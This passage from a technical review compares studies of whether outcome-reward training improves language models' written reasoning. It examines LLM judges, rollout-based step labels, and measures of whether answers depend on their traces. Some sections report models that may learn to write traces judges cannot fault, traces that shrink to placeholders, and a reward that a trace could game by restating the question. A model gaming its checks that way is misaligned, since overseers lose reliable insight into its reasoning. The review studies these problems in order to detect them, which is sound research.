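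Ding and colleagues found even less improvement. In their training run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose steadily, but about 30% of right answers had flawed reasoning throughout training, according to the judge Qwen3-32B. This result is compatible with the theorem, which concerns valid traces as a share of all traces. If accuracy doubles from 40% to 80% and 30% of right answers remain flawed, valid traces rise from 28% to 56% of all traces and false positives rise from 12% to 24%, so a reader who sees only right answers is as likely as before to see flawed reasoning.

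The same team found that correct answers with flawed reasoning were most common on questions the model had only begun to solve, and suggested that these answers help the model make early progress. When the team penalized them as heavily as wrong answers, the model improved more slowly at first but later reached higher accuracy.

### The judge behind the measure

CoT-Pass@K is only as accurate as the model that judges the reasoning. Wen and colleagues had a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, assess each trace three times. They reported results for traces that passed at least once, at least twice and all three times, and they inspected some difficult cases by hand. Repeating the check guards against random errors, but the same model may miss the same mistake every time.

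*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested this judge and two larger ones, with almost the same instructions, on edited versions of 720 solutions that had right answers. One edit changed a number in the middle of the reasoning, another changed only the final answer, and a third replaced the right answer with the same wrong value wherever it appeared.

| Share of solutions approved | Original judge | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
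|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 90% | 98% | 93% |
| Wrong number in the middle | 92% | 98% | 93% |
| Wrong final answer only | 71% | 34% | 18% |
| Same wrong answer throughout | 62% | 54% | 25% |

None of the judges reacted to the wrong number in the middle of the reasoning. The two larger judges mostly rejected wrong final answers, but accepted them more often when the reasoning agreed with them. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning lowered approval by only 3 to 8 points.

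The edits were small, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether each changed number affected later steps, so some edits may have been harmless. One judge, Qwen3.6, accepted only 62% of right-answer solutions from the older Qwen2.5 models, the family that Wen and colleagues studied, but 95% of those from newer models. The average gap between Pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 was 19.7 points for the older models and 4.1 for the newer ones. The newer models may reason better, or they may just write traces that these judges are less likely to reject.

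The same uncertainty affects the original comparison. Wen and colleagues note that the trained model may instead have learned to write traces in which the judge could not find errors. Their evidence that reasoning improved is credible for the conspicuous mistakes they inspected, such as the rhombus, but much weaker for subtle ones.

*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025), which also used a model as the judge (OpenAI's o4-mini), had similar results. Reinforcement learning on probability questions reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's errors in derivation, copying and arithmetic, generally by more than fine-tuning on worked solutions did.

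### Does the answer depend on the trace?

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of training but measured whether the model's answer depends on its reasoning trace and whether someone could recover the answer from the trace alone.

For the first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), they cut a trace of *T* tokens short after *k* tokens and force the model to answer. Let $\pi_k$ be the probability it then gives to its original answer, and $\pi_T$ the probability after the full trace. CIR is the average difference between the two:

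$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(\pi_k,\pi_T).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For two probabilities *u* and *v* of a single event, it is

$$\text{JS}(u,v)=H\!\left(\tfrac{u+v}{2}\right)-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[H(u)+H(v)\right],$$

where $H(x)=-x\log x-(1-x)\log(1-x)$. It is zero when the probabilities are equal. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.05 for the first nine tenths of the trace and 0.95 from then on. With logarithms to base 2, its CIR is about 0.64. If the probability is already 0.90 when the trace begins and only creeps up to 0.95, CIR is below 0.01, because the model had practically settled on the answer before it wrote anything.

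The second measure is sufficiency of reasoning (SR). A program deletes the final answer wherever it appears in the trace, leaving a trace *t′*. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, then tries to follow *t′* to an answer twice, first with the question and then without it. If it answers $v_1$ the first time and $v_0$ the second, then

$$\text{SR}=\mathbf{1}[v_1=v_0],$$

which is 1 when the two answers agree and 0 when they differ. If they agree, the trace presumably contained enough information to reach the answer without the question.

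Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on each of 40 tasks separately. The tasks came from ReasoningGym, a collection of computer-generated problems that includes geometry, ciphers, matrix operations and small sudokus. They chose tasks the model could sometimes solve but had not mastered. Each training run used GRPO with 20,000 examples, eight traces per question and at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

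CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures tended to stay low where they started low, and they rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

Some traces had degenerated into vague plans. On matrix problems, for example, the model often restated the operations without carrying them out, even though its accuracy had improved. By the end of its training on the number puzzle futoshiki, a similar-sized model, Llama 3.2-3B, wrote only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text in its instructions.

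To find out whether the traces were helping, the team trained the model again on the same tasks but made it answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the model that wrote traces was on average 5 points less accurate than the one that did not. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. This comparison is the strongest part of the study because it does not depend on either measure being a perfect test of reasoning. On the tasks with low CIR and SR, the model evidently learned to get the answer without useful written steps.

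### What the two measures cannot show

Neither CIR nor SR measures whether the reasoning is valid. A trace that says "write 16 over 64, cancel the 6 from each, and keep what is left" could score well on both, because the model may rely on the invalid cancellation to reach 1/4, and a reader could follow it to the same answer without seeing the question.

A valid trace can also score badly. A capable model can simplify 16/64 to 1/4 without writing any steps, so even a perfect derivation would have a CIR near zero. If the trace is only "divide the top and bottom by 16", SR will also be zero, because a reader without the question doesn't know which fraction to divide. In practice, anyone using the trace would have the question.

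Another weakness of CIR as a test of dependence is that cutting a trace short removes information as well as reasoning, so the answer's probability can fall even if the model wasn't following the argument step by step. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that SR is lenient in another way, because a trace can point clearly to an answer but omit some of the steps needed to justify it.

### Two remedies

The first remedy was a little fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues prompted OpenAI's o3-mini to explain solutions as if teaching a student, using eight tasks on which both measures had been close to zero. They trained the model on these traces but not on the final answers.

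Without this preparation, CIR ended at about 0.05 and SR below 0.1. With 64 example traces, CIR ended at about 0.4 and SR at about 0.65. With 512, CIR was about the same and SR reached 0.75. Two or eight examples also raised both measures, but by less. Accuracy rose from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets.

The second remedy needed no expert traces. The team added CIR or SR to the answer reward during reinforcement learning, estimating CIR at only ten points in each trace to save computation. Rewarding one measure generally improved the other, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the answer reward alone. Because a model could raise SR by repeating the question in its trace, the team also used a stricter version that deleted any restatement of the question, and the improvement remained. The added rewards did not improve accuracy on tasks that the model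 could barely solve initially.

A later test was less favourable to the CIR reward. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others.

| Training reward | Trained puzzles | New puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.0% | 37.0% |
| Answer only | 34.5% | 41.8% |
| Answer and CIR | 32.5% | 34.2% |
| Answer and SR | 31.0% | 43.8% |
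| Answer and CRoS | 34.5% | 46.8% |

The CIR reward reduced accuracy only slightly on the trained puzzles, as the original study found, but it made the model worse on new ones. *CRoS* argues that the reward encourages less informative traces. This is plausible given the formula, since a model can raise its CIR by delaying the decisive step until the end. The *CRoS* reward instead measures how much less likely the answer becomes when the lines of a trace are shuffled, which keeps the content of each line intact. It did better here, but it still measures how much the answer depends on the trace, not whether the steps are true.

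### Can both findings be right?

In the two main papers, Wen and colleagues tested whether the steps contain errors, while Yu and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the steps and whether a reader can follow them to it. The papers seem to contradict each other, but a model could make fewer mistakes in its traces while relying on them less.

The two studies also used different models and problems. Wen and colleagues' main comparison used a 32-billion-parameter model and competition mathematics, which few models can solve without written work. Yu and colleagues used a model about a tenth of that size, which could learn to solve many of its puzzles without written work. When Yu and colleagues trained on the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, their results were much closer to those of Wen and colleagues. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

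The theorem helps explain the difference. If a model's answer does not depend on its trace, sound and unsound steps are equally likely to be followed by a right answer. Then *a* equals *b*, both average advantages are zero, and the reward does not favor sound steps. Tasks with very low CIR are probably close to this case. Answer-only reward therefore seems most likely to improve reasoning when the model needs its written steps to succeed and unsound steps usually lead to wrong answers. Even then it can leave successful shortcuts in place, and in a study of chess it made the reasoning worse.

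There is little evidence from larger models. Yu and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model, whose SR generally improved during training, although its CIR still ended close to zero on some tasks. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) reviews other studies in which post-training weakened the link between trace and answer, and examines the same question in models that rate image quality. No one appears to have published CIR or SR results for a model as large as the one Wen and colleagues studied, let alone for the leading commercial models. Such results are hard to predict because larger models make fewer errors in their steps but can also solve more problems without writing the steps down.

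## Inferring which steps are sound from final answers

An answer-only reward gives every step of a trace the same credit. A process reward model can score each step separately, but training it requires labelled steps, and human labels are expensive. Since 2023, researchers have tried to derive these labels from the answer key, usually by having a model finish the same partial trace several times.

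### Finishing a trace many times

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". To label step *t*, they cut the trace after it and give the question and the steps so far to a language model called the completer. The completer writes *N* rollouts, and a program compares each rollout's answer $a_j$ with the known answer $a^*$. The soft label is the share of rollouts that match:

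$$y_t^{\text{soft}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_j=a^*].$$

The hard label is 1 if any rollout matches and 0 if none does:

$$y_t^{\text{hard}}=\max_{j}\ \mathbf{1}[a_j=a^*].$$

These are Monte Carlo estimates, which are made from random samples. The developer then trains a process reward model to predict the labels. If the label is *y* and the predicted score is *s*, the loss is −[*y* log *s* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s*)]. The trained model can score new traces without rollouts or an answer key.

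Wang, Li and colleagues labelled the steps in about 440,000 solutions, using eight rollouts per step, and trained a reward model on the labels. They used this model to choose among 256 solutions that DeepSeek-67B wrote for each of 500 competition problems. The chosen solution had the right answer for 47.0% of the problems, compared with 45.4% for majority voting and 45.3% for a reward model trained only on whether each solution's answer was right.

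A ten-step trace needs 80 rollouts at this rate. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which uses fewer because it looks only for the first error. It starts with rollouts from the middle of the trace. If any succeeds, it assumes that the error comes later, and if none does, that it comes earlier. It then repeats the test on the remaining half, so a 16-step trace needs about four tests instead of 16. OmegaPRM also stores the rollouts in a tree and starts new searches from them, favouring rollouts that failed where most others succeeded. With the same computing budget, it produced 75 times as many labels as testing every step.

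The paper reports that a version of Gemini Pro improved from 51% to 69.4% on competition problems, but the step labels account for little of the gain. Majority voting among 64 solutions reached 67.2%, and weighting the votes by step scores added 2.2 points.

### What eight rollouts measure

Suppose a step in a trace gives 17 × 24 as 398 instead of 408. The completer continues from that step eight times. In five rollouts it recalculates the product and reaches the right final answer, and in the other three it carries the mistake through. The soft label is 5/8 (0.625). The hard label is 1, which marks the wrong step as correct.

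Another trace begins a difficult geometry problem with a true and useful observation, but the completer can't find the argument that uses it. All eight rollouts fail, so both labels are 0 and the sound step counts as wrong.

Adding rollouts makes any step more likely to be marked sound, which helps if the step is sound and does harm if it is wrong. If the completer succeeds from some point one time in ten, the chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. With 64 rollouts it is 99.9%. Wang, Li and colleagues labelled 160 steps of grade-school maths solutions by hand. With four rollouts, hard labels agreed with theirs on 86% of the steps. Agreement was lower with more rollouts, probably because the extra rollouts reached the correct answer from more of the wrong steps.

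As *N* grows, the soft label approaches a definite quantity:

$$V_t=P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{question},\ \text{steps }1,\dots,t),$$

where the completer writes the rest of the trace. This is the chance of finishing correctly from that point, not the soundness of the step. It depends on which completer does the finishing, whereas the step is sound or unsound regardless. A stronger completer gives up on fewer sound steps but rescues more wrong ones. One that has memorized the answer, as the models that wrote miracle steps may have done, could reach it from almost anywhere. Even so, Wang, Li and colleagues found that a completer gave better labels after training on the same questions, so on school arithmetic the extra ability seems to have outweighed that risk.

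Luo and colleagues tried to limit both failures by removing questions that their model always or never solved in 32 attempts.

### Rollouts against people and model judges

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained separate copies of one 7-billion-parameter model on step labels from rollouts, from a larger model acting as judge, and from people. In the first test, best-of-8, each copy chose one of eight solutions to each problem and was scored only on whether the final answer was correct. In the second, ProcessBench, it had to find the first wrong step in a trace or recognize that there was none. The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed traces and accuracy on sound ones.

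| Source of step labels | Examples | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge, same new data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Training on human labels gave by far the best error detection with the fewest examples. The advantage was clearest on olympiad problems, even though the annotators had labeled only easier ones. On one olympiad dataset, the model trained on the new rollout labels found the first error in 12.7% of flawed traces and accepted 41.3% of sound ones. The model trained on human labels found the first error in 35.7% of flawed traces and accepted 87.3% of sound ones. If rollouts often fail after sound steps in hard problems, a model trained on rollout labels would be likely to reject many sound traces.

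The best-of-8 scores show none of this. They are within two points of each other, all below the 66.2% from majority voting, and the new rollout labels score highest. Suppose that only one of eight solutions has the right answer, and that it contains a flawed step. A model that judges steps well gives all eight solutions low scores and may choose one with a wrong answer. A model that misses the flaw but predicts that the solution will reach the right answer chooses it, and the choice is counted as correct. Best-of-8 therefore rewards predicting the chance of a right answer, which is also what rollout labels measure.

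Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on traces with a right answer and a wrong step. The model trained on Math-Shepherd data located the error in 3.8% of cases on average, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on human labels. These averages are rough because one of the four datasets had only seven such traces. Four published process reward models were largely checking answers, giving their lowest score to the final step, where the answer usually appears, in more than 40% of solutions.

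### Correcting the labels

Zhang and colleagues proposed keeping an example only if the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was. This removed about 60% of the data, and training on the rest gave roughly the same ProcessBench score as training on the full set with the judge's labels. A model trained on a larger filtered set reached an F1 of 73.5 and scored 67.6% on best-of-8, finally beating majority voting. But the judge had 72 billion parameters, so much of the information about the steps came from the judge rather than the answer key.

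The filter may also explain why two studies reached different results on soft and hard labels. Luo and colleagues found that soft labels produced more accurate step classifiers (70.1% against 63.3%). Zhang and colleagues found little difference before filtering and a clear advantage for hard labels afterwards. If three of eight rollouts from a sound step succeed, its soft label is 0.375, which reflects the difficulty of the remaining work. Once the judge has removed most of the rescued errors, the hard label of 1 describes the step better.

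A model that detects errors well may still be poor at choosing which partial solution to continue. Cinquin and Pleiss (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, used the process reward model for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to guide a search through partial solutions to 23 problems. The search did not do significantly better than choosing among complete solutions, and the scores became less reliable estimates of success further into the reasoning.

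*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) adjusts for the difficulty of the question by dividing the success rate after a step by the success rate from the bare question. It accepts the step if the ratio is above 0.5. If a step lowers the rate from 7/8 to 2/8, the ratio is 0.29 and the step fails, though its hard label would be 1.

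Neither earlier example would change, at least with simple counts (the actual method weights rollouts by their probability). The wrong product would still pass, because the success rate from the bare question can't exceed 1, so the ratio is at least 0.625. The geometry observation would still score 0. Sun and colleagues take more samples on hard questions, which makes it less likely that every rollout from a sound step fails. In choosing among 128 solutions from Gemma2-2B, using their 50,000 labelled steps gave 38.0%, compared with 35.8% using a much larger set of human labels. That comparison has the same weakness as best-of-8.

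In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied where rollout labels go wrong. The labels tended to place the first error too early on questions the completer rarely solved, and too late, though often only slightly, on questions a strong completer usually solved. They therefore labelled errors only on questions the completer usually solved, and divided its scores by its success rate on each question. They also used soft labels for the two steps before the apparent error, because the real error might be there.

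With 197,000 examples and no judge, this method reached an F1 of 59.1, slightly above the 56.5 for human labels. Human labels still gave a score about five points higher on one of the two olympiad datasets. The 28.9 from Math-Shepherd data is a fairer baseline than the 19.9 used in the abstract, which is the score of the untrained model when prompted to act as a judge.

A third correction targets the rescued errors. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, found that hard labels matched human labels on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on the model that wrote the rollouts. They had a small judge read each successful rollout and did not count the success if the rollout had explicitly corrected the step being scored. If all five rescues in the multiplication example said that 398 was wrong, the step would now score 0. Agreement with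 the human labels rose to between 67% and 71%.

They then retrained the process reward model several times, replacing a label with the model's own score whenever the two differed by more than a set threshold. F1 was 30.4 with ordinary hard labels, 44.3 with the judge's corrections and 57.4 after the retraining. The judge can't correct the label of a sound step from which every rollout fails, so only the retraining can. That works only if the model's scores are more reliable than the labels they replace, and it wouldn't remove mistakes common enough for the model to learn.

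### Step scores without rollouts

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use neither step labels nor an answer key. They take a trace, suppose that its first error is at step *j*, and write a plus sign after each earlier step and a minus sign after step *j*. A language model then supplies the probability of each sign, and the score for that position is

$$S(j)=\log p_j^{-}+\sum_{t<j}\log p_t^{+}.$$

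One method scores several traces in one long text, so the marked traces at the start serve as examples for the later ones. Reinforcement learning then trains a process reward model to propose error positions that score highly. The reward model's F1 averaged 48 over ProcessBench's four datasets, compared with 37 for the same language model judging traces one at a time. Because the supervision comes from the language model's own judgments of what looks correct, a persuasive error can go undetected.

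In their best-of-8 test, this model averaged 60.1%, while nine models trained with step or answer labels scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. One of the nine was the filtered model that scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. Gadetsky and colleagues see the close scores as evidence that a reward model can be useful without locating errors precisely. That conclusion is reasonable for finding right answers, but the test doesn't show whether the chosen traces are sound.

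Implicit process rewards do use the answer key, but without rollouts. Gadetsky and colleagues credit the idea to work by Yuan and colleagues and to PRIME, a 2025 method by Cui and colleagues. It uses two copies of a language model. The reference copy stays fixed, while the other learns from complete traces whose only label is whether the answer was right. The score for a trace *y* on question *x* is

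$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained and reference copies give to the trace, and β is a scaling constant. Training raises the score of traces with right answers and lowers it for the rest. Because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token:

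$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}.$$

If "398" is a single token with a probability of 0.10 in the reference copy and 0.05 in the trained one, its score is β log 0.5, or −0.69β.

To see what these scores estimate, add them up to token *t* and call the sum $q_t$. Now fix the trace up to that point, let the reference copy write every possible ending, and average the ratio π/π_ref over the finished traces. The average equals the ratio for the fixed part alone, because the trained copy's probabilities for all the endings add up to 1. This gives

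$$q_t=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\!\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\mid y_1,\dots,y_t\right].$$

The sum $q_t$ is therefore a kind of average of the final scores the reference copy would reach from that point, with extra weight on high scores. If the final scores predict right answers, $q_t$ estimates the prospects of success, much as a soft rollout label does, and $r_t$ is the change one token makes to that estimate. An error that the reference copy usually repairs lowers $q_t$ only slightly, as it would a soft rollout label.

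Zhang and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter models trained this way. Both had an F1 of about 31, close to the result with Math-Shepherd data. They located 24% and 27% of the errors in solutions that reached right answers, well above 3.8%, but they also rejected more than half of the sound solutions to grade-school problems.

### Can outcome feedback replace process feedback?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from outcome feedback is statistically no harder than learning from process feedback, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. The results above therefore do not imply that final answers always contain too little information to learn from.

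In their setting, a trace has *H* steps. At each step the model is in a state $s_h$, takes an action $a_h$ and earns a reward $r^*(s_h,a_h)$. Process feedback reveals every reward, while outcome feedback reveals only their total, *R*, which lies between 0 and 1. The learner has a fixed dataset *D* of traces with their totals and a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. It picks the function whose step rewards best add up to the totals:

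$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\sum_{D}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H}r(s_h,a_h)-R\right)^2.$$

Let *J*(π) be the average total reward of a policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and let $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ be the same average according to $\hat r$. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|D|}},$$

where the symbol ≲ leaves out a constant factor. A method designed for process feedback can then use $\hat r$ in place of the true step rewards. Keeping the error bound fixed takes an amount of data proportional to *H*³, which can be large but does not grow exponentially with the number of steps.

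The number *C* expresses the coverage assumption. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy and the policy that produced the data take a given action in a given state:

$$C=\max_h\sup_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s_h=s,\,a_h=a)}{d^{\text{data}}(s_h=s,\,a_h=a)}.$$

Suppose there are 20 steps with two options each, and the state is only the step number. The data comes from random choices, while the new policy always takes the first option. The new policy takes each of its actions twice as often as the data does, so *C* is 2. The ratio for its whole sequence of 20 actions is 2²⁰, more than a million, but the theorem depends only on *C*.

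Totals can be enough because traces share states. If many beginnings lead to the same state and many endings follow it, $\hat r$ must predict the total for every combination. It can still assign 0.3 too much credit before the state and 0.3 too little after it, because these errors cancel in the total. So $\hat r$ can be accurate about whole traces and still be wrong about individual steps.

In ordinary language models, however, the state is usually all the text so far, so different beginnings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage condition then essentially becomes coverage of whole traces, which can make *C* exponentially large. The theorem also applies only to data collected in advance. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies learners that collect their own data and finds a fundamental gap between the two kinds of feedback.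 One example is a problem that is easy to learn with a reward for each step but harder to learn from final outcomes alone.

Jia and colleagues also show that rewarding each step by a policy's chance of success after it, which soft rollout labels estimate, can train the wrong behaviour. In their counterexample, the policy that maximises these scores falls at least a third short of the best achievable total reward. Adding up the scores can reward a model repeatedly for staying in a promising position. Rewarding the change in the chance of success at each step avoids this problem and keeps the best policy the same as under the original reward.

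Even where the theorem applies, it concerns how to earn a reward, and it treats process and outcome feedback as describing the same reward. If that reward is 1 for a right answer, process feedback in the theorem's sense is 0 at every step until the last. A trace that cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 therefore earns the full reward, even though that step is invalid. A person who marks each step as sound or unsound supplies a different reward, whose total is the number of sound steps. The theorem could apply to soundness if an examiner reported only that total, but an answer key doesn't contain it.

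## Step-by-step checking by people and by models

Labels derived from rollouts estimate the chance of reaching the right answer after a step. Checking whether the step itself is sound requires reading it. People did this in the first large studies, and language models have since taken over much of the work because they are faster and cheaper.

### Step labels from people

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared two ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. One version learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer, as in STaR. The other learned to imitate worked solutions written by people. Each version then wrote 96 solutions per problem and was graded on its most common answer. Their error rates were similar, at 23.5% for the first and 22.3% for the second. People who read a sample of the solutions with right answers found at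 least one wrong step in 19.8% of those from the first version and 11.4% of those from the second.

One problem was to find how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The answer-trained model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", then multiplied 6 by 2 to get the correct answer, 12.

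The team also paid for step labels to train on. After removing about a fifth of the data for quality, they had 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on whether each solution's answer was right, and used them to choose among the 96 solutions. Their best system made reasoning errors in 3.4% of the solutions where it got the right answer, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system.

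That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step feedback, because the earlier system used a different model and the 3.4% system combined imitation of human solutions with a reward model trained only on final answers. A closer comparison is between a model trained directly on final-answer correctness, at 12.4%, and one trained with step labels, at 3.8%. Even these figures are rough, since the 12.4% would be 2.1% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 22.8% if one rater were enough.

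The reward model trained on final answers agreed with the human step labels on 85% of steps, but with its own training labels on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspected that it was easier for the model to recognize a sound step than to work out the answer. They warned that the result might not hold in other fields, because wrong steps seldom lead to right answers in mathematics.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder competition problems and about 800,000 step labels. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and usually stopped at the first negative one. Before starting, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test problems. The team mostly gave them solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current reward model, because each contained at least one error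 the model had missed.

The reward model learned to predict the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82. If just one of them is at 0.2 instead, the score drops to 0.17.

The largest reward model trained on step labels chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting. But the two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the team ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They gave the same solutions three kinds of label:

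- a verdict on each step, up to the first error
- one verdict on the whole solution's reasoning
- a check of the final answer.

The large reward model supplied the step verdicts and the whole-solution verdicts, because human labels would have cost too much. Training on step verdicts produced the best small reward models, and training on answer checks produced the worst. Whole-solution verdicts and answer checks both give one label per solution. Lightman and colleagues attribute the gap between these two to solutions that reach the right answer through incorrect reasoning, which an answer check labels as good.

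The two studies seem to disagree about whether step feedback improves final answers. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to scale, since they had about 80 times as many step labels. In their controlled comparison, a few step labels worked about as well as many answer labels, which matches the earlier result. The difficulty of the problems probably matters too, because most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere. Learning where a solution goes wrong then provides much more information than learning only that it is wrong.

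The two studies also judged the chosen solutions differently. Uesato and colleagues had people read them, but Lightman and colleagues graded only the final answers, so the 78.2% doesn't measure how many of the solutions were sound. The models in both studies are now several generations old, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest.

Labelling has become more laborious since then because the solutions that need checking are harder. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) needed more than 500 hours of expert work to label 1,860 steps in olympiad solutions, or about 16 minutes per step, including three rounds of review. At that rate, one person working full-time would need more than a century to produce 800,000 labels. Checking solutions in other subjects requires different experts. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited experts to annotate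 long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban.

### What the judge sees

A model judge needs a trace divided into steps, instructions on what counts as an error, and whatever context the developer decides to include, and changing any of these can change its verdict.

A solution has to be divided into steps before the steps can be checked. Models separate their steps with line breaks, but some break after every fragment and others put several deductions in one paragraph. If a step contains four claims, one verdict has to cover all of them, and the judge may overlook a false one among three true ones. *ProcessBench* used a language model to move the breaks so that each step contained a complete piece of reasoning, and discarded any solution whose final answer changed in the process.

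The developer can then show the judge a single step, the step with everything before it, or the whole trace. A single step is often enough for a factual claim, such as the medical statements that Jiang and colleagues had a judge assess. But a true step may not follow from the ones before it, and the judge can't check that without them.

Showing only the earlier steps creates a different problem, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*. Suppose step 2 of a trace states, without working, that 391 is prime. A judge reading forward may accept this. If step 5 divides 391 by 17 and gets 23, the judge may reject step 5 for contradicting step 2, although step 5 is right. Their method also checks whether each step can support the next one, examines any mismatch in finer detail, and looks for the step that best explains it.

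A judge that sees the whole trace can go back to earlier steps, but it also sees the final answer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among judge biases, where a judge ignores faulty steps and looks only at the result. The three judges that Taşaltı and colleagues tested fit this description, since they often rejected a wrong final answer but didn't react to a wrong number in the middle of the trace. The explanation can also affect a judge's verdict on the answer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that a plausible explanation shifted verdicts even when the image, question and answer stayed the same.

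An answer key makes it easier for a judge to notice that something has gone wrong, but it also makes the judge more likely to approve every step that leads to the listed answer. If the key is wrong, it can lead the judge to reject a sound trace. Without a key, the judge has to rely on its own solution and may approve a mistake it would have made itself.

A full reference solution helps annotators more than the final answer alone, but it also biases them more. Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators a full solution, while Lightman and colleagues gave only the final answer to avoid favouring one method. *ProcessBench* supplied reference solutions because even annotators with doctoral-level mathematics hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, but it told them to check each step of the model's own approach.

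A judge's strictness also depends on its instructions. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) tested a prompt, adapted for *ProcessBench*, that told the judge to be "as critical as possible". The prompt did not improve the performance of the small model Qwen3-8B on Hard2Verify's harder problems.

Judges also need a rule for steps that follow correctly from an earlier mistake. *ProcessBench* avoids this issue by having judges identify only the first error. The standard Hard2Verify prompt, which *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reproduces, requires the judge to mark every step that depends on an error as incorrect. Under that rule, one early error can cause most of a trace to be marked incorrect, so step error rates are comparable across studies only if the studies used the same rule.

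### How well judges find errors

*ProcessBench* contains 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote for problems from four mathematics datasets. At least three experts examined each solution. If they disagreed, the team added up to two more and discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed. This removed about 30% of the solutions. Among the flawed solutions that remained, the first three experts agreed on where the error was 67% of the time for grade-school problems and 48% for the hardest set. A judge's score on hard problems therefore measures agreement with labels that experts found difficult to settle, and it excludes the most disputed cases.

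The team selected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers from each dataset. The experts found errors in many of the solutions with right answers, especially on harder problems.

| Dataset | Level | Right-answer solutions with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 51.8% |

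These rates are for models from 2024 and count both false statements and missing justifications that affect a solution's validity. Every model made more of these errors on harder problems.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B appears to have the best *ProcessBench* score of any process reward model, at 78.3, and Pandit and colleagues describe it as the state of the art. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) still ranked a model from the same family first overall in its comparison, and attributed that model's lead to large-scale step supervision.

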